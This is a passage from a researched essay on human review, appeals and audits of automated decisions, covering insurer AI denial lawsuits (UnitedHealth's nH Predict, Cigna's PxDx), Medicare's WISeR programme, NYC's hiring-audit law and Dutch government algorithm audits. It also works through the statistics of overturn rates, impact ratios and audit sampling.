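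Some researchers conclude that people should not interfere with a system that performs better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. According to Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues argue in JAMA that if AI is consistently better than people, letting people correct it will probably make its results worse.

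This argument is strong when the person and the software have the same information, as in a written case, but weaker when the person can find out something the software lacks. Even if the software in the rent example were far better than any caseworker at reading bank statements, a caseworker could still learn from a phone call that a deposit was a loan.

People also make different mistakes from software, so a well-designed process could use their judgment to correct some of the software's errors. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Always knowing which of the two to believe would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%, but it is hard to know when to believe the person. Sonnet and Gemini were more likely to fail on the same questions, so a second model would have been a less useful check than a person.

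Review may be easier if people and AI agents check for different kinds of error. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three laboratory experiments in which a person worked with several AI agents. The person caught 18%, 8% and 18% of the errors that were corrected. The agents often found faults in code and logs, while the person looked at the graphs and noticed results that made no scientific sense. The agents also caught the person's mistakes, such as a value that was wrong by a factor of ten.

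### Who takes the blame

Suppose a caseworker reviews 200 automated recommendations a day and 5% of them are wrong. If she catches 36.7% of the errors, she still approves about six wrong decisions a day, or nearly 1,400 in a working year of 220 days. Her managers have much more control over that number than she does, because they chose the software and set her caseload, but her name is on the file when one of those decisions seriously harms someone.

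Gaube and colleagues call this the most serious danger of badly designed oversight, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Some professional rules make it more likely. Ashoo's *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) quotes a 2024 policy of the US Federation of State Medical Boards, which says doctors who use AI "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". The same policy acknowledges that doctors may be unable to explain how the system reached its recommendation.

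There is a case for a rule like this, because doctors can examine the patient, order another test or ignore the software, and if nobody is responsible, everyone can blame someone else. A doctor who approves a report without reading it deserves criticism. But most participants in the heart-sound trial did not notice that the system was failing, even though they were listening carefully enough to judge the recordings well without it. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may need to share the accountability, since they can see results across many patients.

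A fair division of responsibility would hold reviewers accountable for errors they could have caught with the information, time and authority they had, and the deployer accountable for the rest. If an agency's own tests show that its caseworkers catch one error in five, the agency knows that the other four will reach applicants, and it should not discipline the caseworkers who approved them.

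## Do appeals put wrong decisions right?

When a wrong decision gets past the reviewers, the person it harms can often appeal. An appeal can bring in facts that neither the software nor the reviewers had, such as a letter from a doctor. But somebody has to ask for it, and in US health insurance most people never do.

### What an appeal needs

Suppose an 80-year-old woman is recovering from a broken hip in a nursing facility. Software predicts that patients like her need 17 days of care. On day 17 her insurer stops paying, although she can't yet climb the stairs at home.

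She first needs to be told that the insurer used software. Otherwise she will assume that a doctor studied her case and disagreed with her own doctor, and argue against a medical opinion that nobody formed. If she knows that the date came from a prediction, she can ask which patients it was based on and whether they lived alone.

She also needs reasons she can dispute. "Further care is not medically necessary" gives her no specific claim to dispute. If the letter states that she can climb a flight of stairs unaided, her physiotherapist can quickly disprove it.

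Without access to the evidence, she may never learn why the insurer believed this. Perhaps the physiotherapist's latest note never arrived. To find out, she needs the facts the software used about her, its prediction and the rule that turned the prediction into an end date, but not the source code. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes legal scholar Jennifer Oliva's proposal to require US developers of coverage software to disclose enough to support patients' appeals.

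The person who hears the appeal must be able to restore her coverage and willing to look at the case afresh. The insurer applied the prediction correctly, so a reviewer who checks only that will uphold the denial.

The insurer also needs a deadline for answering appeals, because a favourable answer after two months doesn't help someone who needs care tomorrow. The patient's deadline for appealing has to be long enough for a sick person to meet.

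Finally, she needs protection while the appeal is pending, which here means the insurer keeps paying. Otherwise she has to pay the facility herself or go home before it is safe. If she wins later, she may get her money back, but she could already have been injured in a fall at home.

### Prior authorisation

US health insurers often require doctors to get their approval before providing a treatment. This is called *prior authorisation*, and insurers use it to avoid paying for unnecessary care. Monahan cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning, mostly for prior authorisation and similar checks.

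The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people. It covered 33 million people in 2024. That year its insurers decided 52.8 million requests to approve care in advance, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. They denied 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. Appeals therefore reversed about 380,000 denials at least in part, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged.

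KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has newer figures, for 2025, from the largest insurers in three programmes. They cover only "standard" (non-urgent) requests.

| | Requests denied | Appealed denials overturned | Automatic outside review if the insurer upholds a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
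| Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes | 14% | 47% | No |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace, for people who buy their own insurance | 18% | 43% | No |

The Medicare Advantage figures do not show that insurers became stricter in 2025 or that appeals became less successful, because KFF calculated them differently and included only six insurers. Insurers also did not have to publish how many people appealed.

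The inspector general of the US health department has suggested that automatic outside review may explain part of the difference between the programmes. Insurers have a reason to look carefully the first time if they know an independent body will see every denial they uphold. The table does not prove this, because the three programmes also cover different patients and treatments.

### What an overturn rate leaves open

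Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests. Patients appeal 100 of the denials and win 80. If the appeal decisions are all correct, 80 of those denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 900 denials, and any number of them could be wrong. The insurer could therefore have made anywhere from 80 to 980 mistakes with the same 80% overturn rate.

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, v the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed denials that are wrong. The share of all denials that are wrong is then

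w = a·v + (1 − a)·u

Appeal records show how many denials patients appealed and how many appeals they won, but not how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. Suppose patients appealed 1,000 of 10,000 denials and won 800. If those appeals were decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 8%, if none of the 9,000 unappealed denials were wrong, to 98%, if all of them were. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range. For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the range is 9% to 98%.

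The share of unappealed denials that are wrong (u) may differ from the share of appealed denials that are wrong (v). Doctors may appeal only their strongest cases, which would make u lower than v. But the patients with the most to lose may be too ill to appeal, which could make u higher.

A random sample of the 900 would narrow the range, because it would include people regardless of why they did not appeal. If the insurer reopened 100 of these cases and found that 20 denials were wrong, the best estimate would be 180 wrong denials among the 900, and 260 among all 1,000. Allowing for chance, the total would probably be between about 200 and 340.

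The people who recheck the sample have to do what an appeal would do, including asking the doctor for missing documents. KFF notes that a high overturn rate could mean either that insurers should have approved the requests at first or that the requests lacked paperwork. Checkers who only reread the same incomplete file would miss the second group. They should also record which kind of mistake they find, because a better form might prevent missing paperwork, but only a better rule would prevent denials of requests that should have been approved at first.

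### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The best-known statistic about automated denials is an overturn rate. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, over a tool called nH Predict. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital.

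The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026), UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before the algorithm determined that his rehabilitation was complete. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

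The lawsuit alleges that patients who appealed such denials won about 90% of the time, that only about 0.2% appealed, and that the company knew this. As Potter explains, the widely repeated claim of a "90% error rate" comes from the success rate of those appeals. Out of 10,000 denials, these figures would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and they don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. If the allegation is true, the 0.2% is more worrying than the 90%, because it means that appeals reversed almost none of the denials.

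Potter also reports that internal documents set a 2023 target to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of their predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average stay, staff could still keep one patient longer than predicted, but they would have to send others home sooner to compensate.

UnitedHealth describes the tool as a guide, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that qualified physicians, "not AI", decide whether care is medically necessary, and that the tool helps care providers and caregivers plan a patient's recovery (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). A physician may well have signed every denial, but the dispute is about how free those physicians were to depart from the tool's prediction.

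In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts with members and its duty of good faith, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over documents going back to 2017, including records of how it evaluated and paid its care coordinators and medical directors. She did not make it disclose the source code or medical guidelines behind nH Predict. She noted a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using the tool and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind it. That increase does not show whether the additional denials were wrong.

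No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told the parties in September to propose extensions (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. Arguments over a class action in that suit will run until April 2027 under the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

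### Cigna's PxDx

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system checks claims for payment after patients have had a test or treatment. It compares the code for the procedure with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's policy does not cover that procedure for that diagnosis, the claim goes to one of the company's medical directors, who can sign the denial.

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. That is about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

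Patients sued Cigna in 2023, arguing that it had promised them a doctor's judgment but had only rubber-stamped decisions. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which gives both sides' positions, Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that PxDx speeds up payment of covered claims. It also says that medical directors rely on evidence-based policies, and that its letters give specific reasons and explain how to appeal. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

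Cigna has a point about time, because comparing two codes does not take five minutes. If a policy clearly excludes a test for the patient's condition, a longer look at the same codes would not change the result. But a code can be wrong or leave out the symptom that justified the test, and a doctor would have to open the medical record to find out. Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a denial if an appeal showed the test was necessary. For those patients, the appeal may be the first time anyone considers their condition, so if they do not appeal, it may never happen.

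In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not alleged enough facts to support it, Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. He allowed some of them to argue that Cigna breached its duties to members and violated California's unfair competition law. Two named plaintiffs remain. In August 2026 the two sides asked the court for a schedule that would give them until March 2027 to argue whether the case can be a class action, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

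### Medicare's WISeR programme

The US government runs traditional Medicare itself, through the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), and has required prior authorisation for only a few services. On 1 January 2026, CMS began testing AI for prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers treatments such as skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve stimulator implants and some orthopaedic pain procedures.

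Private technology companies assess the requests. CMS pays each company a share of the spending its reviews prevent, adjusted for quality measures, so a company can earn more by denying more. At a hypothetical $500 for each denial that stands, a company that denied 1,000 requests and lost 80 of 100 appeals would earn $460,000, whether or not the 900 unappealed denials were right. CMS could weaken that incentive by checking a random sample of unappealed denials and reducing the payment according to the errors it found.

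CMS replies that licensed clinicians, not machines, make the final decision to deny a request, and that WISeR does not change what Medicare covers. It chose services for WISeR that it considers vulnerable to fraud, waste or abuse. An earlier CMS programme, which required prior authorisation for regular non-emergency ambulance journeys, supports part of this defence. KFF reports that it saved about $650 million over four years, and CMS expanded it nationwide after it met the programme's requirements. But that result is about prior authorisation in general and does not show how often WISeR's clinicians catch the software's mistakes.

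The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for records about WISeR in March. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, write that the records EFF had already released showed delayed and denied care, "operational chaos" and reports of harm to patients. EFF published more than 800 more pages in October. EFF campaigns for stricter limits on automated decisions by government, and reports of harm do not show how common it is, but they are a good reason for CMS to find out before it extends the programme.

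### Who does not appeal

An appeal is worth the trouble if

p × V > c

where p is the patient's chance of winning, V is what she would gain and c is what the appeal costs her in time, money and effort. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a $100 blood test. With an 80% chance of winning, an appeal is worth $80 to the patient on average, and if it would take an afternoon, she may just pay the bill. If the insurer makes the same mistake 300,000 times, patients lose $30 million, even though hardly any of them had a good reason to appeal. ProPublica reported that Cigna itself expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

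Appeals are also hardest for the people least equipped to make them. Someone with dementia or no family nearby may not be able to appeal at all. KFF says appeals can be complicated and time-consuming, and a quarter of the insured adults in its earlier research had difficulty understanding specific terms their insurer used.

Patients may also underestimate their chances of winning an appeal. About four in five Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded in 2024, but few people who receive a denial are likely to know that. Each insurer could print the success rate of appeals against its decisions on every denial letter at almost no cost.

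Doctors can appeal for their patients, so a patient's chances also depend on whether her doctor has staff to do the paperwork. The share of denials appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. A low share is not necessarily a bad sign, since doctors and insurers that work closely together may settle disagreements before a formal denial.

### Correcting one case or every case

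An appeal normally changes one decision but not the rule that produced it. Australia's government could therefore lose case after case over Robodebt and still use averaged income to calculate other people's welfare debts.

Whether one successful appeal should reopen other cases depends on what went wrong. Suppose an insurer's system denies a scan because it finds no accepted diagnosis code in the patient's file. If her doctor forgot to enter the code, the insurer needs to correct only her case. If the doctor entered the code but the developer had left it off the list of accepted diagnoses, every denial with that code is suspect.

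The insurer should then stop using the list and search its records for the other patients, say 2,000 of them. It can pay at once if the records show that a claim should have been paid, and ask for more information if they are inconclusive. It should write to all 2,000 instead of waiting for them to apply, because people who did not appeal the first time are unlikely to do so now. A refund will not help the patients who went without the scan, so the insurer should offer them the scan if they still need it. The insurer can do all this only if it has kept the data and the version of the rule used for each decision.

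Class actions can cover people who never appealed, but only if their cases have enough in common. Cigna argues that its reasons for denial differ from claim to claim, so a court cannot decide them together. The patients argue that Cigna treated them all alike by giving none of them a proper medical review. Both could be right, because a court could decide for all the patients at once whether Cigna reviewed claims properly, but would have to look at each claim to decide whether the test was necessary. The court could therefore order a new review of every claim without ordering Cigna to pay them all.

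The families suing UnitedHealth argue in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members paid too much for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the review they had been promised. This loss would not depend on whether a particular denial was wrong. In September the court allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the *filed-rate doctrine*, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. If the families win on their overpayment claim, many people who never appealed could receive money, but nobody would have reconsidered their denials.

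Reopening old decisions is expensive, and insurers and public agencies need cases to become final at some point. A time limit is therefore reasonable, but it should not run while the organisation knows about the fault and has not told the people affected.

### Do easy appeals invite weak claims?

Insurers have reason to worry about making appeals too easy. Each appeal takes a clinician's time, which members eventually pay for through premiums, and many weak appeals would delay the strong ones. Some appeals are weak. In traditional Medicare, only 28.7% of first-level appeals against prior authorisation denials succeeded in 2022.

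Medicare Advantage's record is more encouraging. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, yet more than 80% of appeals succeeded in each year from 2019 to 2024. If most of the additional appeals had been weak, the success rate should have fallen noticeably. Insurers' rules also changed over this period, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows no sign that weak appeals were crowding out good ones.

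An appeals process can improve even as its success rate falls. Suppose a simpler process raises the number of appeals from 100 to 300 and the number of successful ones from 80 to 160. The success rate drops from 80% to 53%, but 80 more people get what the insurer owed them. If each appeal costs $150 to decide, the 200 extra appeals cost $30,000, or $375 for each additional correction. That is well worth paying to correct the denial of a $5,000 treatment, but not of a $100 blood test. For small claims, the insurer would do better to ask for missing information before denying a claim and to correct faulty rules for everyone at once.

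Continued payment during an appeal is the feature most likely to attract weak claims, because a patient with no case could gain a few more days of care. If care costs $400 a day and ten patients each wait ten days for a decision, the insurer pays $40,000. If eight of them win, it owed $32,000 of that anyway, so continued payment costs it an extra $8,000. Without continued payment, those eight would have had to pay the $32,000 themselves or go without care. If only three won, the insurer would lose $28,000, but it could cut that loss to $8,400 by deciding each appeal within three days.

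## What can audits find?

Auditors choose which decisions to examine, so audits, unlike appeals, can include decisions that nobody contested. Auditors can estimate how many patients wrongly lost cover and never appealed, or discover that a hiring tool rejects one group far more often than another, but each kind of audit finds only certain faults.

### Four kinds of audit

| What auditors examine | How | What they can expose | What they can miss |
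|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | They read the records of how the developer and deployer designed, tested and approved the system | Missing tests, or a rule that contradicts the law | A system that does not work as its documents describe |
| Outcomes | They compare results between groups, or with what happened later | Uneven selection rates, or a poor proxy | Why the results differ, and who received a wrong decision |
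| Single decisions | They recheck a case, or rerun it with some facts changed | A misread file, or a rejection that depended on someone's sex | Factors they did not think of changing |
| The organisation | They interview staff and check who monitors the system and can stop it | Reviewers without authority, or complaints that nobody reads | Errors that a well-run organisation has not noticed either |

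Auditors can also read the source code, which would have been the quickest way to find that the Arkansas software ignored diabetes. *Ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making systems* (Mökander and Axente, 2021) treats audits of code, of the reasons behind decisions and of their effects as complementary. It recommends running at least part of the audit continuously, because some systems keep learning while in use.

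### Comparing selection rates

Suppose hiring software selects 200 of 1,000 male applicants (20%) and 120 of 1,000 female applicants (12%). The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so for women it is 12/20 = 0.6. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. A low ratio is a good reason to investigate, but the employer might be able to show that fewer of the women held a licence the job requires.

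A high ratio is only weak evidence that the software makes sound decisions. If the software ignored the applications and picked 20% of people at random, it would select about 200 men and 200 women. The ratio would be close to 1 and the software would pass, although it could not tell a good applicant from a bad one and the employer could not give anyone a reason for their rejection.

With fewer applicants, the same random software would often fail. If 50 men and 50 women applied, the ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance more than half the time. The impact ratio also measures only one kind of fairness, which can conflict with others, such as equal error rates.

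### How many decisions to check

To estimate how often a system is wrong, auditors can recheck a random sample of its decisions. If the true error rate is e, the chance that a sample of n decisions contains no errors is

(1 − e)^n

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of containing no errors. Auditors who find no errors in 300 randomly chosen decisions can therefore be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. When they find no errors in a large sample of another size, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions sampled.

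The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, the limit rises to 2%. Auditors can miss errors for the same reasons as other reviewers, so someone should test them too, for instance with planted errors.

A sample of 300 may also contain very few people from a small group. If 2% of applicants use a wheelchair, the sample will include about six of them. Finding no errors in those six cases is compatible with an error rate of up to 39% for wheelchair users. To lower that limit to 1%, the auditors would need a separate random sample of 300 wheelchair users.

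Auditors can find errors faster by reviewing complaints than by sampling decisions at random. If 2% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain about six errors, while 300 complaints might contain 100. This makes complaints the better source for learning what goes wrong. But that rate of one in three applies only to people who complained, and many others may not know that software was involved, so a random sample is better for estimating how often errors occur.

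### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best-studied attempt to require audits. Employers that use certain automated hiring or promotion tools must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios every year by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Employers must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law does not require auditors to examine age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

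*Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Among the 267 advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The others may still have been complying with the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

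Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in those reports were below 0.8, perhaps because employers withheld bad results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Withholding an audit can be cheaper than publishing it, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for a single violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case.

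Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers do not hide every unfavourable result. Because each audit contains many ratios, many audits can include a low one even if most ratios are high.

The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose that software selects 20% of men and 36 of the 200 applicants known to be women (18%), so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the software rejected them all, the rate for women would be 36 out of 300, or 12%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected them all instead, the ratio would be about 2.3.

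Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. They acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the figure was 28%.

The law's measure can also miss disparities in how employers use a tool. For software that scores applicants, auditors report the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above it, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200 applicants, and 140 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 60/140, or 0.43.

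Some audits used no real applicants. The law allows "test data" when there are too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. With enough invented applicants, random scores will produce ratios close to 1 however the tool treats real people.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one breach. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

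The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, 75% went to the wrong place. A lack of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

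### Auditing government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the Dutch government spends money and carries out policy, tested nine government algorithms in 2022. It looked at governance, the model and its data, privacy, IT management and ethics. Only three met all the basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). One of the three decides whether people are medically fit to drive, so a system can make important decisions about people and still pass.

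Many of the faults concerned the organisations more than the models. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Two had outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of these two, the National Office for Identity Data, could not check for itself whether its software assessed passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The police did not check for bias in the Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when crime is likely.

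The audit could not show how common such faults were, because it covered only nine algorithms, which the auditors had chosen to include both simple and complex ones. A later, wider survey, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), reports that 70 government organisations were using or had used 433 AI systems. For more than half of these systems, the organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks, and only 5% appeared in the public register. The organisations supplied these figures themselves and had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

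The Court of Audit still examines three algorithms a year, according to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, it would need 144 years to examine all 433 algorithms. Many of them are experimental or trivial, but the Court cannot be the only auditor.

In February 2026, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found that OxRec, an algorithm used by the probation service, might discriminate and often underestimated the risk that someone would reoffend, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026). The service uses OxRec about 44,000 times a year to help advise judges and prosecutors. Even complete paperwork would not have made its predictions accurate. The service's director called the findings "very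 confrontational", DutchNews.nl (2026) reported.

### Auditing one decision at a time

An impact ratio of 0.6 does not show which women the software should have selected. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes a method that reruns every decision with the applicant's protected characteristics changed. In one of his examples, it works as follows:

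1. The auditor separates the factors that should not affect the decision (sex, race and being over 40) from those that may (education, working hours and type of employer).
2. The software scores the applicant as she is. She gets 28.1 points, which means rejection.
3. The auditor changes her sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged groups and leaves everything else the same. The software now gives her 66.3 points, enough to advance.
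4. The protected characteristics therefore cost her about 38 points. Because they also changed the result, the auditor flags the decision.
5. After doing this for every applicant, the auditor ranks the flagged decisions by the size of the change and sends them to people for review.

Barach tested the method on US census records, treating an income above $50,000 as if it were selection for a job. Changing the protected characteristics reversed 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. When reviewers started with the largest changes, they found 55% of the wrongly rejected people by checking 5% of all decisions. Checking members of disadvantaged groups in no particular order would have found 6%. The advantage shrank as the search went on, and finding 90% of the wrongly rejected people required checking 54% of decisions.

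On the 100-point ranking measure, the size of the change scored 96.3 at identifying reversed decisions, compared with 67.2 for group membership. Barach defined a biased decision as one that the same rerun reversed, so the score shows only that large changes tend to reverse decisions. It is not strong evidence that the method detects unfairness, because no independent judge assessed whether the reversed decisions were unfair.

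The test was also easier than a real audit. Barach trained the models himself and gave them each person's sex and race directly. Commercial hiring software may infer these from details such as a first name or membership in a women's sports club, and the auditor would have to think of changing those details. When Barach reversed all the flagged decisions, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below 0.8. The remaining gap came from factors such as education and working hours, which the method treats as legitimate. Validation is needed to determine whether they are legitimate for a particular job.

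The method's explanations are incomplete too. For the applicant who lost 38 points, the explanation accounted for only 21.5, with 9.8 attributed to being a woman, 7.2 to her age and 4.5 to her race. The rerun is better evidence than the explanation, which comes from a simpler model that imitates the real one and so does not have to add up to the real change.

If software uses random selection, it may give different answers to identical applications, so a rerun may reverse a decision by chance. The auditor should therefore first rerun some applications unchanged to measure how often this happens.

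### Who chooses the auditor?

Under Local Law 144 the auditor must have no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays for the audit. An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, suggests that this arrangement matters a great deal. The factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the going price was often too low to cover the measurements. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories.

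In that half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the pollution standard. The new rules reduced these false reports by 80%, even when the same auditors worked under both systems. The factories then cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

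The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than fairness. But impact ratios are simple to calculate, and a city could assign auditors at random and pay a second auditor to recalculate some of the results from the original records. The Comptroller's second review, for example, found 17 potential breaches.

Auditors inside an organisation can be useful if they do not report to the people who run the system. Mökander and Axente consider this independence essential, whether the auditor is a public body, a contractor or a special internal team.

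### What auditors need to see

An independent auditor with the wrong data will still miss faults. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules for Local Law 144 do not specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process, or how the auditor should access the algorithm. If recruiters ignore the tool's recommendations for some groups, an audit of the tool alone will not reveal this.

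Most employers rent their software, so neither they nor the auditors they hire can usually inspect the developer's training data. A per-decision audit may not require that data, because the auditor only needs to submit altered applications and see the scores. But an auditor does need it to find out whether the developer trained the tool on biased records. Employers should therefore make sure the contract grants this access before they sign it.

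Public auditors can meet resistance as well. In 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit told parliament about its examination of iTrechter, a police algorithm that uses profiles. In the profiles the auditors examined, the police had given objective reasons for the characteristics used, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. They had no comparable safeguard against indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral characteristic puts one group at a disadvantage. Members of the Dutch House of Representatives asked whether the police had explained why they could not give access to information about the system's security. There may be good reasons to keep such details from the public, but those reasons are weaker when a national audit office requests the information.

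### Who has to act?

After the 2022 Dutch audit, the minister responsible for digital government promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Court of Audit called the reactions of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. That October, the government told the Dutch House of Representatives that every local police team had access to the Criminality Anticipation System's results. The Court of Audit could recommend a check for bias, but it was up to ministers to require one.

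Switching a system off is not always the right response. After the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A deployer should compare the faulty system with whatever will replace it, as Amsterdam did when it tested its caseworkers.

In New York, nobody has a clear duty to act on a bad impact ratio. The city can fine an employer for not publishing an audit but not for what the audit shows. The federal agency that enforces discrimination law could investigate, but employers do not have to send it their audits. *Null Compliance* suggests setting a minimum ratio and collecting all the reports in one public place. Someone would then have to decide what to do about tools that fall below the minimum, though software that picked candidates at random would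 pass.

A better rule would name the person who must respond to an audit, set a deadline and state what happens if the fault remains. Depending on the fault, the consequence might be suspending the tool, correcting its rule or reopening past decisions. The regulator also needs to know which systems exist. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that a separate state audit criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, but this could reflect better reporting, more tools or both.

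### Can a weak audit do harm?

Good audits have led to improvements that other safeguards did not. Doctors corrected little of the racial bias in the US health-care software, but its manufacturer found a way to remove most of it after Obermeyer and colleagues audited the results. Even Local Law 144 has had some effect. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city. This may not reduce discrimination, because nobody has to audit the recruiters who replace them.

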